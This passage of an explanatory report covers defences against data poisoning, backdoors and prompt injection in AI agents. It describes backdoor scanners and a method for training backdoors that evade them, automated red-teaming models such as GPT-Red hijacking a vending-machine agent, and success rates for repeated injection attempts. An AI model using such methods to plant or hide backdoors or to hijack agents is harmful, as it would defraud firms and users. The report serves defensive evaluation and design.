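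Nearly all the datasets in these tests consisted entirely of poisoned answers, which gave the attacker unusual control, and the effect depended on the poisoned share. Someone who sells a complete dataset could plausibly have that much control, but someone who posts comments online is much less likely to. Draganov and colleagues did not test human reviewers, though they found nothing suspicious in the samples themselves. They recommend combining filters with provenance records and audits of the trained model. The 2026 review *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* lists many such defences but still calls preventing poisoning in large language-model pipelines an open challenge.

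### Scanning finished models for backdoors

A buyer who receives a finished model has no training data to filter but may be able to examine the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2019 to test how well this works. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

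Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester can compare them with similar models known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

In the main test on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly, but every trigger in that test worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' results varied widely, and the worst were roughly as accurate as random guessing. That is a small sample, and detectors in an earlier round on question answering lost little accuracy on weak backdoors. But an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need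 a reliable trigger. A trigger that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once if the attacker submits 20 invoices.

False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models develop similar flaws naturally. A model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a detector can mistake that shortcut for a planted trigger. The teams also could not be sure of removing a backdoor once they had found it. The programme did not cover models with more than about 7 billion parameters, so its results provide little evidence about the largest ones.

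Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and a newer scanner uses this to detect them. The scanner, described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases and scores each by its effect on the model's attention and output. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, but it requires the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a model they reach only over the internet. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These results are encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

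The scanner works best when the trigger is a set phrase and the response is always the same. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying premise on a backdoor triggered by a topic, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 passages the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor.

Attackers can also design a backdoor to evade a particular scanner. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the parameters alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When the attacker changed the training to avoid the parts of the model that the method examines, the method recovered none of 16 triggers, and the attack remained just as effective.

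### Deep partition aggregation

Filters and scanners try to recognise poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, instead limit how much influence each record can have, so their defence works even if the poison looks perfect. It has three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training record and use it to assign the record to one of, say, 500 parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
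3. Give every model the same input and take the most common answer.

Each record belongs to one part, so inserting or removing a record affects only one of the 500 models. Levine and Feizi assume the worst, that a single bad record gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote. Suppose 300 models call a payment legitimate, 120 call it fraudulent and the other 80 ask for more information. The attacker's most efficient move is to switch a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. In general:

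records tolerated = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down

In this example, that is (300 − 120) / 2 = 90. After 90 switches the vote is tied at 210 each, so the exact limit is 90 if ties go to the original answer and 89 if they don't. Altering an existing record counts as removing one and inserting another, so the attacker could alter only about 45 records. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers inputs that contain a trigger, provided that the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

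The certificate guarantees that the answer will not change, which is different from guaranteeing that it is right. It can never exceed half the number of parts, so more protection requires more parts, and each model then has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the cost on two standard sets of images:

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Inserted or removed images tolerated, for the median test image |
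|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 45% | None |

A model can learn to recognize digits from a few dozen examples, but photographs take more. The bank's fraud model would also run short of examples. To guarantee an answer against 300 planted payments, the winner must lead by at least 600 votes, which is impossible with 500 parts. With 2,000 parts, a vote of 1,300 to 700 would barely be enough. But each model would then learn from only 500 of the million payments, and if 1% of payments are fraudulent, it would see about five frauds.

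This trade-off may be unavoidable. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and each part's model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

### Why language models are harder to certify

A frontier language model needs an enormous amount of text. If a developer divided the 2 trillion tokens used for the largest Llama 2 model into 500 parts, each part would have 4 billion tokens, fewer than the smallest training set in the 250-document study. Training a separate model on each part would produce 500 weak models instead of one strong one, and the developer would have to run all of them for each answer.

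Voting on text is also difficult. Five hundred models might express the same correct answer in 500 different ways, so no version would get more than one vote. The models could instead vote on one token at a time, but each token depends on the ones before it, so an attacker who changes an early token also changes the text on which every later vote is based.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) partly solves the second problem. It distinguishes stability, where an attacker cannot change the output at all, from validity, where an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often what matters, because some changes, such as a different opening word, are harmless, unlike a different account number. The paper's method calculates how many records an attacker would have to poison to make a chosen harmful token or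 phrase win the vote.

They tested the defense on agents that choose which software tool to use. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. In the median case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agents choose a different tool. The agents picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models on a single graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though using enough processors in parallel could bring it back down.

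Ghitu and Wicker also divided preference data into 20 parts and tried real attacks that poisoned 10% of the data. For one model, the attack's success rate fell from 49% to 6%, and it fell in every other case too. These results are better than the certificates alone would suggest, because a real attacker rarely gains full control of a model with one record.

All of these defenses protect fine-tuning and preference data for models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, but not pretraining. The 500 agents were copies of one base model, so if that model already had a backdoor, all 500 could vote for the attacker's answer.

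Documents that a model looks up are easier to protect this way because no retraining is needed. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 method in which the model answers separately from each retrieved document and then combines the answers. This limits the influence of one planted document among ten, but it cannot help if an attacker has planted most of the retrieved documents.

### What a buyer can ask a supplier

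Most buyers will never see the training data for the models they use. The agencies advise them to ask developers for assurances about the data and its sources, and for formal certification that the training data contained no known compromised data. This certification is weak because it covers only known compromises, so a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can truthfully sign it. The agencies would also like suppliers to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work, but they call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and prescribe no method.

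A buyer can reasonably ask for more specific information:

| Request | What a good answer establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A signed model, and the signer's identity | Nobody has changed the model since the supplier signed it | Whether it was already backdoored |
| An inventory of base models and datasets | Whether a newly reported compromise affects the product | Sources that the supplier omitted or did not know about |
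| Test results for filters, including on poison made to look normal | Which known attacks the filters catch | How they handle new ones |
| The largest number of examples that one outsider could have contributed, and the delay before the supplier used them | How much effort an attack would take | Whether anyone made that effort |
| Results of a backdoor scan, with the types of trigger tested | That the scan found no backdoor of those types | Other triggers, and backdoors designed to avoid the scan |
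| A promise to report compromised sources within a set time | That the buyer will hear about problems the supplier finds | Problems that nobody finds |

Suppliers may refuse some of these requests because they consider their data a trade secret, and a small firm has little leverage over a large AI company. But none of the requests requires the supplier to hand over the data. The question about outsiders' contributions may be the most revealing, because a supplier can say that no outside contractor wrote more than 40 of the fine-tuning examples only if it has kept provenance records for each contributor. A supplier that replies only that its data is "carefully curated" probably hasn't kept such records.

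## Testing a system against attackers who adapt

A buyer who gets good answers about a supplier's data still has to find out how the finished system behaves under attack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker gets the intended result. An attack success rate of 1% is a much poorer guide to how the system will behave in future than an error rate of 1%.

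### Why averages work for errors but not for attacks

Suppose the firm tests its invoice assistant on 2,000 random invoices from last year and finds 10 misreadings. If next year's invoices are similar, it can expect an error rate of about 0.5% again.

The firm then tries 100 hidden notes that attackers have used elsewhere, and one works. The 1% attack success rate is accurate for that collection, but not for an attacker who finds the note that works and sends only that one.

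A fixed collection also loses its value once developers have seen it, because they can train a model to ignore those particular notes and raise its score without making it better at resisting new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

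A low average success rate can also hide how many tasks are vulnerable. In July 2026 Anthropic published tests of its model Claude Opus 5 on 40 coding tasks, with 200 attempts to hijack each. Only 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts worked, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 tasks, so an attacker who kept trying could hijack about a third of them.

### Surfaces, attempts and safeguards

Anthropic now breaks down attack success rates by number of attempts, by whether safeguards are on, and by surface, the kind of environment where an agent reads outside content and acts on it. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 that varied widely across these conditions. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in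 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

At that time, OpenAI published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but did not separate them by surface or number of attempts. Google reported only that Gemini 3 was more resistant than its earlier models. A few months later, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they still differed in ways that made quick comparisons unreliable.

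Gray Swan, a security company, built a shared test with British and American government institutes and several model developers. It held public competitions in which people tried to hijack AI agents, and kept the attacks that worked on many models. Each attack is meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

In the July results, 0.2% of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 30.4% of the time against one of the other two versions and 43.9% against the other.

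By September, Gray Swan had more attacks to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model's release, gives results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, including 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios. Attacks succeeded least often against Fable 5.1, at a rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, probably because of the new attacks. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

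Anthropic has an interest in publishing a comparison it wins, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the conditions do not obviously favour Claude. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against prompt injection, but tested the other models through their public versions, which may have had such safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that people had attacked in the recent competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals.

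Anthropic's tests on particular surfaces are harsher. For coding and operating a computer, it uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that practises on the same scenarios used in the test. The safeguards in these tests are "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second program also blocks actions that look dangerous. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

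| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older version of Shade | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

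In the coding tests, attacks succeeded only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that screens requests for attempts to misuse it for hacking and diverts suspicious ones to Opus 4.8. The classifier diverted about 64% of the stronger attacker's requests, and roughly nine in ten of those attacks succeeded. The attacker failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

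A safeguard against one kind of misuse therefore seems to have made the product easier to hijack. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this, so testers need to attack the whole product in the configuration that customers use.

These figures are already a few months old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, although it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the small Claude Haiku 5.5 also improved. Anthropic announced two more models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their system card also covers prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026),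 and is the place to start for a buyer choosing between current models.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If every attempt had the same chance p of working, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For Sol, p is 3.1%, so 15 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.969^15 of the time, or about 38%. The measured rate was 20.0%. The attempts were not independent, because some scenarios resisted repeated tries while others gave way easily. The same thing happened with other models:

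| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

A simple model with two kinds of scenario fits Sol's results well. Suppose attacks never work in 78% of scenarios, and each attempt works 14% of the time in the other 22%. One attempt then succeeds about 3.1% of the time overall (0.22 × 0.14), and 15 attempts succeed about 20% of the time. Further attempts would help the attacker very little, because the rate could never exceed 22%. The independence formula, by contrast, predicts 96% after 100 attempts.

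The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for three different numbers of attempts, which allows a rough check of the model with two kinds of scenario. Fitting that model to the rates for one and ten attempts implies that about 61% of scenarios are vulnerable and that each attempt on those works about 8% of the time. The model then predicts a success rate of 61% within 100 attempts, close to the measured 63%. One good fit does not prove much, but this prediction is far closer than the 99% from the independence formula.

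A firm most needs to know which scenarios are vulnerable. The published 20% success rate would be wrong for a firm that uses Sol to read invoices. If that task were among the 22% of scenarios where Sol is vulnerable, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 90% of the time, and otherwise the attacker would always fail.

The independence formula does not set an upper limit either, because it assumes that the fifteenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker who can see why one note failed may write a better one.

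### No successes in 129 scenarios

In July's browser test, Anthropic ran ten attack attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with the strongest safeguards on.

This doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If a share v of all such scenarios were vulnerable, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − v)^n. The largest value of v that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

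95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 129 scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%. (Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same answer.) For September's test of Fable 5.1, which had 110 scenarios and no successes, it is about 2.7%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios with no successes.

The cautious choice is to calculate July's bound from the number of scenarios. Using all 1,290 attempts would lower the bound to 0.2%, but that calculation requires the attempts to be independent, and repeated attempts on one scenario are not.

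The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. For the September browser test, red-teamers developed attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer models. The result is good evidence that the safeguards stop attacks written for another model, but someone who had practised on Fable 5.1 with the safeguards on might do better.

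The coding tests show how much a better attacker can change the result. July's figure of 0.56% for Opus 5 came from 8,000 attempts, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, which covers sampling error but not better attacks. In September, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model without probes, and in 18.21% with them. Some of the increase came from diversions to Opus 4.8, which July's test did not include, but Anthropic reports that the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

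Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test, not a forecast. It argues that real attackers usually do not know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught. Both arguments are reasonable for an attack on one firm's private system, but weaker for a commercial product that an attacker can buy and practise on.

### GPT-Red and automated attackers

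Organisations find better attacks through red-teaming, or attacking a system on its owner's behalf to discover its weaknesses. Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly train models to do some of the work. OpenAI described one such model for its browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (15 July 2026) describes a much stronger one, trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs.

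GPT-Red learns by training against other models. It writes a prompt injection, sees how a defending model responds and tries again. It earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and still completing its task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. Each practice scenario has its own threat model, which specifies what counts as success and what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page.

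To test whether these skills carried over, OpenAI had GPT-Red and human red-teamers attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker could use the same method against the invoice assistant by subscribing to it and testing hidden notes in private.

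OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. This improvement did not carry over to Gray Swan's test, where Sol's rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released before GPT-Red was finished.

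The two tests measure different things, since Gray Swan hides its attacks in content that the agent reads, while the 0.05% covers only direct injections. OpenAI also reports that, on several of its own tests of hidden instructions, Sol resists more than 97% of attacks. But a model's resistance to the attacker it trained against is only weak evidence that it will resist other attackers.

OpenAI noted in an earlier article on red-teaming that automated attackers often reuse known strategies or else produce new attacks that do not work. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a November experiment that shows how this repetition can affect a defence. Researchers at three universities ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks,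 while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The gap could be partly luck, and the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. But the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

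Their explanation is that an attack tool tends to find one trick that works and reword it for task after task. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, so a tool can pass them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of a few tricks learns to resist only those tricks.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new one. Models trained with it resisted ready-made attacks more than 99.5% of the time on a public test, but attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. When a supplier advertises that its agent has survived thousands of attacks, a buyer should ask how many techniques those attacks used.

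### What a usable test report contains

The attack success rate against Opus 5 is 0%, 2.0%, 4.8% or 90.93%, depending on the test. All four figures are accurate, and a supplier could advertise any of them. An overseer can't rely on such a figure unless it is reported with at least five details.

| Detail | Example of a usable statement | How much it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's knowledge | "The testers knew the model and its safeguards. They saw its replies but not its internal scores." | GPT-Red had a description of the vending machine's agent and a simulated copy |
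| The attacker's budget | "Three testers had two weeks and 200 attempts at each task." | Opus 4.5: 4.7% for one attempt, 63% within 100 |
| Adaptation | "The testers practised on this version with its safeguards on." | Opus 5, coding: 2.68% with the older Shade in September, 90.93% with the stronger one |
| Surface | "The assistant read emailed invoices and could prepare payments." | Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts: 0.0% when using tools, 4.1% when operating a computer |
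| Date and versions | "We tested this version on 1 September with the attack set released in August." | Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts: 2.0% in July, 4.8% in September |

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only a model's output from those who also see the probabilities behind it. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows the system's design, as is standard in computer security. They also argue against limiting the attacker's computing power, because they don't consider a defence truly secure if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of processors for 24 hours.

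That is a sensible standard for judging a defence in general, but a firm protecting a particular asset also needs to know how much the testers spent. If they spent €50,000 and failed, the result is reassuring for a firm whose assistant can pay out €5,000 in total, but much less so for one whose assistant can pay out €5 million.

The report should also state what counted as a successful attack, for example whether a payment still awaiting the user's confirmation did. It should include how often the agent completed its ordinary work during the test, since an agent that abandons every suspicious invoice would be very secure but not very useful for processing invoices.

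Exact settings matter because testers make mistakes. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled as having Claude's extended reasoning off had used it, and Anthropic published corrected figures. Such an error is easier to find if the tester and the developer are separate organisations. VentureBeat recommends that firms commission independent red-teaming before deploying an agent, partly because Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluations.

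A supplier of invoice assistants might claim that its product "blocks 99.5% of 7,000 known attacks". This claim leaves out all five details, but it might still satisfy a contract or law that required only "adversarial testing". The supplier could more usefully report that three outside testers who knew the design spent two weeks in November attacking the current version with its safeguards on, tried 12 techniques in 40 invoice tasks, and changed the payee in two tasks. That result looks worse, but the firm could act on it by finding out what the two tasks had in common.

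### Whether measured robustness is good enough

Some people think models are now resistant enough for many uses. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, described Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes a similar view of the browser results but notes that the zero attack success rate depends on the safeguards. Progress has been fast. In the July browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, a model from May, and 3.70% against Opus 5.

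Lower success rates also make attacks less profitable. If an attack costs €2,000 to prepare, the attacker needs a payout of €10,000 to break even at a 20% success rate, but €200,000 at 1%.

This argument is strongest when each attack has a single target. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes, where it can compromise every agent that reads it. The attacker then spreads the €2,000 over a thousand targets, at €2 each. An attacker who has practised on the same product could also do far better than 1%.

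The opposing view is that no test can certify a system as safe from an attacker nobody has seen. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By July 2026 he was more positive. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) still considers prevention impossible in the general case, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks.

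The sceptics are right that a test cannot certify a system as secure. It can show only that particular people, with a particular budget, failed to break the system, and the history of published defences gives good reason to expect that somebody else will succeed. VentureBeat describes a case outside the laboratory, in which researchers at PromptArmor used a hidden injection to steal files through Anthropic's Claude Cowork days after its launch.

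Firms can still reasonably use these systems without a certificate. They already use plenty of other software that nobody can prove secure, and they decide how far to trust it partly by what they would lose if it failed. Tests help with that decision when they compare products under the same conditions or show that an update has made a product weaker.

Based on the September figures, a firm could reasonably let Fable 5.1 read suppliers' web pages with its safeguards on and prepare payments for a clerk to check, but not send €100,000 to a new account unsupervised. The firm would need controls that work even when the model is fooled before allowing that.

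## Limiting the damage a deceived system can do

The usual remedy for hallucination is a more accurate model. If the invoice assistant misreads half as many invoices, the firm loses about half as much to misreadings. Accuracy is a weaker defense against an attacker, who can keep trying and whose success rate nobody can measure in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that some crafted input will deceive the model. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read text from an outsider, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

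David C suggests judging the stakes by working out the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. If the firm could not accept that result, it should restrict the tools with ordinary software, which follows fixed rules whatever text an invoice contains. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

### Limits on payments

Suppose an attacker sends the firm 200 invoices with hidden notes, and each invoice has a 2% chance of redirecting a payment. If the attempts are independent, which is only roughly true in practice, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%.

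The firm retrains the model and halves the attacker's success rate to 1% per invoice. The chance of at least one success falls only to 87%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the firm would have to cut the rate per invoice to about one in 3,900, and the attacker could raise the chance again by sending more invoices.

Suppose the firm leaves the model unchanged but lowers the largest payment the assistant can make without separate confirmation, from €500,000 to €5,000. The table assumes that every successful note results in the maximum payment, so the loss from each unconfirmed payment falls a hundredfold.

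| Success rate per invoice | Limit per payment | Chance of at least one success | Expected loss from 200 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €500,000 | 98% | €2 million |
| 1% | €500,000 | 87% | €1 million |
| 2% | €5,000 | 98% | €20,000 |
| 1% | €5,000 | 87% | €10,000 |

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. An attacker who sends 20,000 invoices can expect 400 successes at €5,000 each, which comes to €2 million again. The firm therefore also needs a limit on the total, such as €20,000 a week in unconfirmed payments to all new accounts combined. An account should count as new for its first three months, because otherwise a thief could make it look familiar with a small first payment. If an unpaid supplier takes four weeks to complain, a thief using new accounts can take at most €80,000 by then, however often the assistant is fooled.

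The software that releases payments has to enforce both limits, because a hidden note could cause the assistant to ignore them. An attacker can still use up the week's allowance, which delays genuine payments to new suppliers and wastes staff time. Larger payments depend on confirmation, and a person who confirms them may be deceived too.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically get every tool, whether or not the current task needs it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists things to restrict: the tools an agent can see, the steps at which it can use them, the values it can enter (such as a recipient or an amount), the data it gets back, and the authority it can pass to another agent.

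The invoice assistant has to read invoices, look up suppliers and submit payments, but not send email, browse the web or edit the supplier database. If it has no tool for sending email, a hidden note can't make it email the firm's supplier list to a stranger.

The guarantee covers only the tools that the firm withholds. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can still leak confidential data in a plausible message. Similarly, an assistant allowed to make payments can still pay the wrong account.

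Permissions are easy to set for an assistant that does one job, but a general-purpose agent needs different ones for each task. *Progent* (2025) has a language model draft the permissions from the user's request and revise them as results come in. Ordinary code then checks every action against them, and any expansion requires approval, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Approval matters because the model that proposes revisions reads the tools' results, where an attacker may have planted an argument for wider access.

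### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read the attacker's text, have access to private data and be able to send information out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea and extends it to other harmful actions, such as payments. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

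- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent.

The invoice assistant has all three. Removing A would mean accepting invoices only from trusted sources, but a supplier can be dishonest or have its email account stolen. Without B, the assistant could not reach the supplier records or the bank. The practical choice is to restrict C by having the assistant prepare payments and a person release them, at least above a certain amount.

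An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to internal systems, then gains that access but permanently loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because the agent may still be following instructions it read on the web.

The rule applies to a single session, so poisoned memory can get around it. A firm should therefore treat memory as untrusted input if text from outsiders could have reached it. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent false statements in an agent's answers, and that users may confirm a warning without thinking. It gives no figures for how many tasks agents complete under the rule. Much of the burden is the time people spend on confirmations.

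### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Most agents choose each step after reading the result of the last one, so any document they read can influence what they do next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an alternative, "plan-then-execute", in which the model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything from outside. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the user's boss, the plan has two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the result to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email but cannot add a third step or change the recipient.

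A stricter version uses two models. The first plans the work and can use tools, but never receives outsiders' text. The second, called the quarantined model, processes that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the second model's answers and inserts them where the plan requires, without showing them to the first model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that this design guarantees an injection cannot add an action, but an injection can still make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

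Restricting the answers a model can give further reduces the damage it can do when deceived. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent finds this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice, so the worst a malicious file can cause is its own inclusion in the email.

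A fixed plan can contain branches for different situations, but an attacker may be able to choose which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model cannot see the screen, so its plan has to cover everything that might appear there. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on a benchmark with simpler tools. When the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, the agent clicked on it, because the plan included dismissing such notices. Checking the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of this attack.

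The design retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt alone, the figure was 28%.

### Tracking where data came from

A fixed plan leaves open which values go into each action. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which dates from 2025, adds a record of where every value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, CaMeL relies on separate models to protect the plan and on labels to protect the data. It could process an invoice like this:

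1. An employee asks the assistant to pay the packaging supplier's latest invoice. The planning model sees only this request and a list of tools. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's account and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount.
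3. The interpreter labels the amount as coming from the invoice and the account number as coming from the supplier database. Anything computed from both gets both labels.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter applies a rule that the firm wrote in advance: the account number must come only from the supplier database. If the program took the number from the invoice instead, the interpreter blocks the payment.

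The rule works the same way however persuasive the hidden note is. But CaMeL's protection depends on someone having written correct and complete rules for every tool, as Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*. The labels also show where a value came from, but not whether it is true. If someone has already replaced the account number in the supplier database, the false number has the right label and the payment goes through.

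Information can also leak through a choice between actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a program that takes one branch if a secret value is 1 and another otherwise. An attacker who sees which branch ran can work out the secret, even though it never leaves the system. To prevent this, the interpreter has to label the choice as well as the data.

Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, labels both. It uses two rules for trust:

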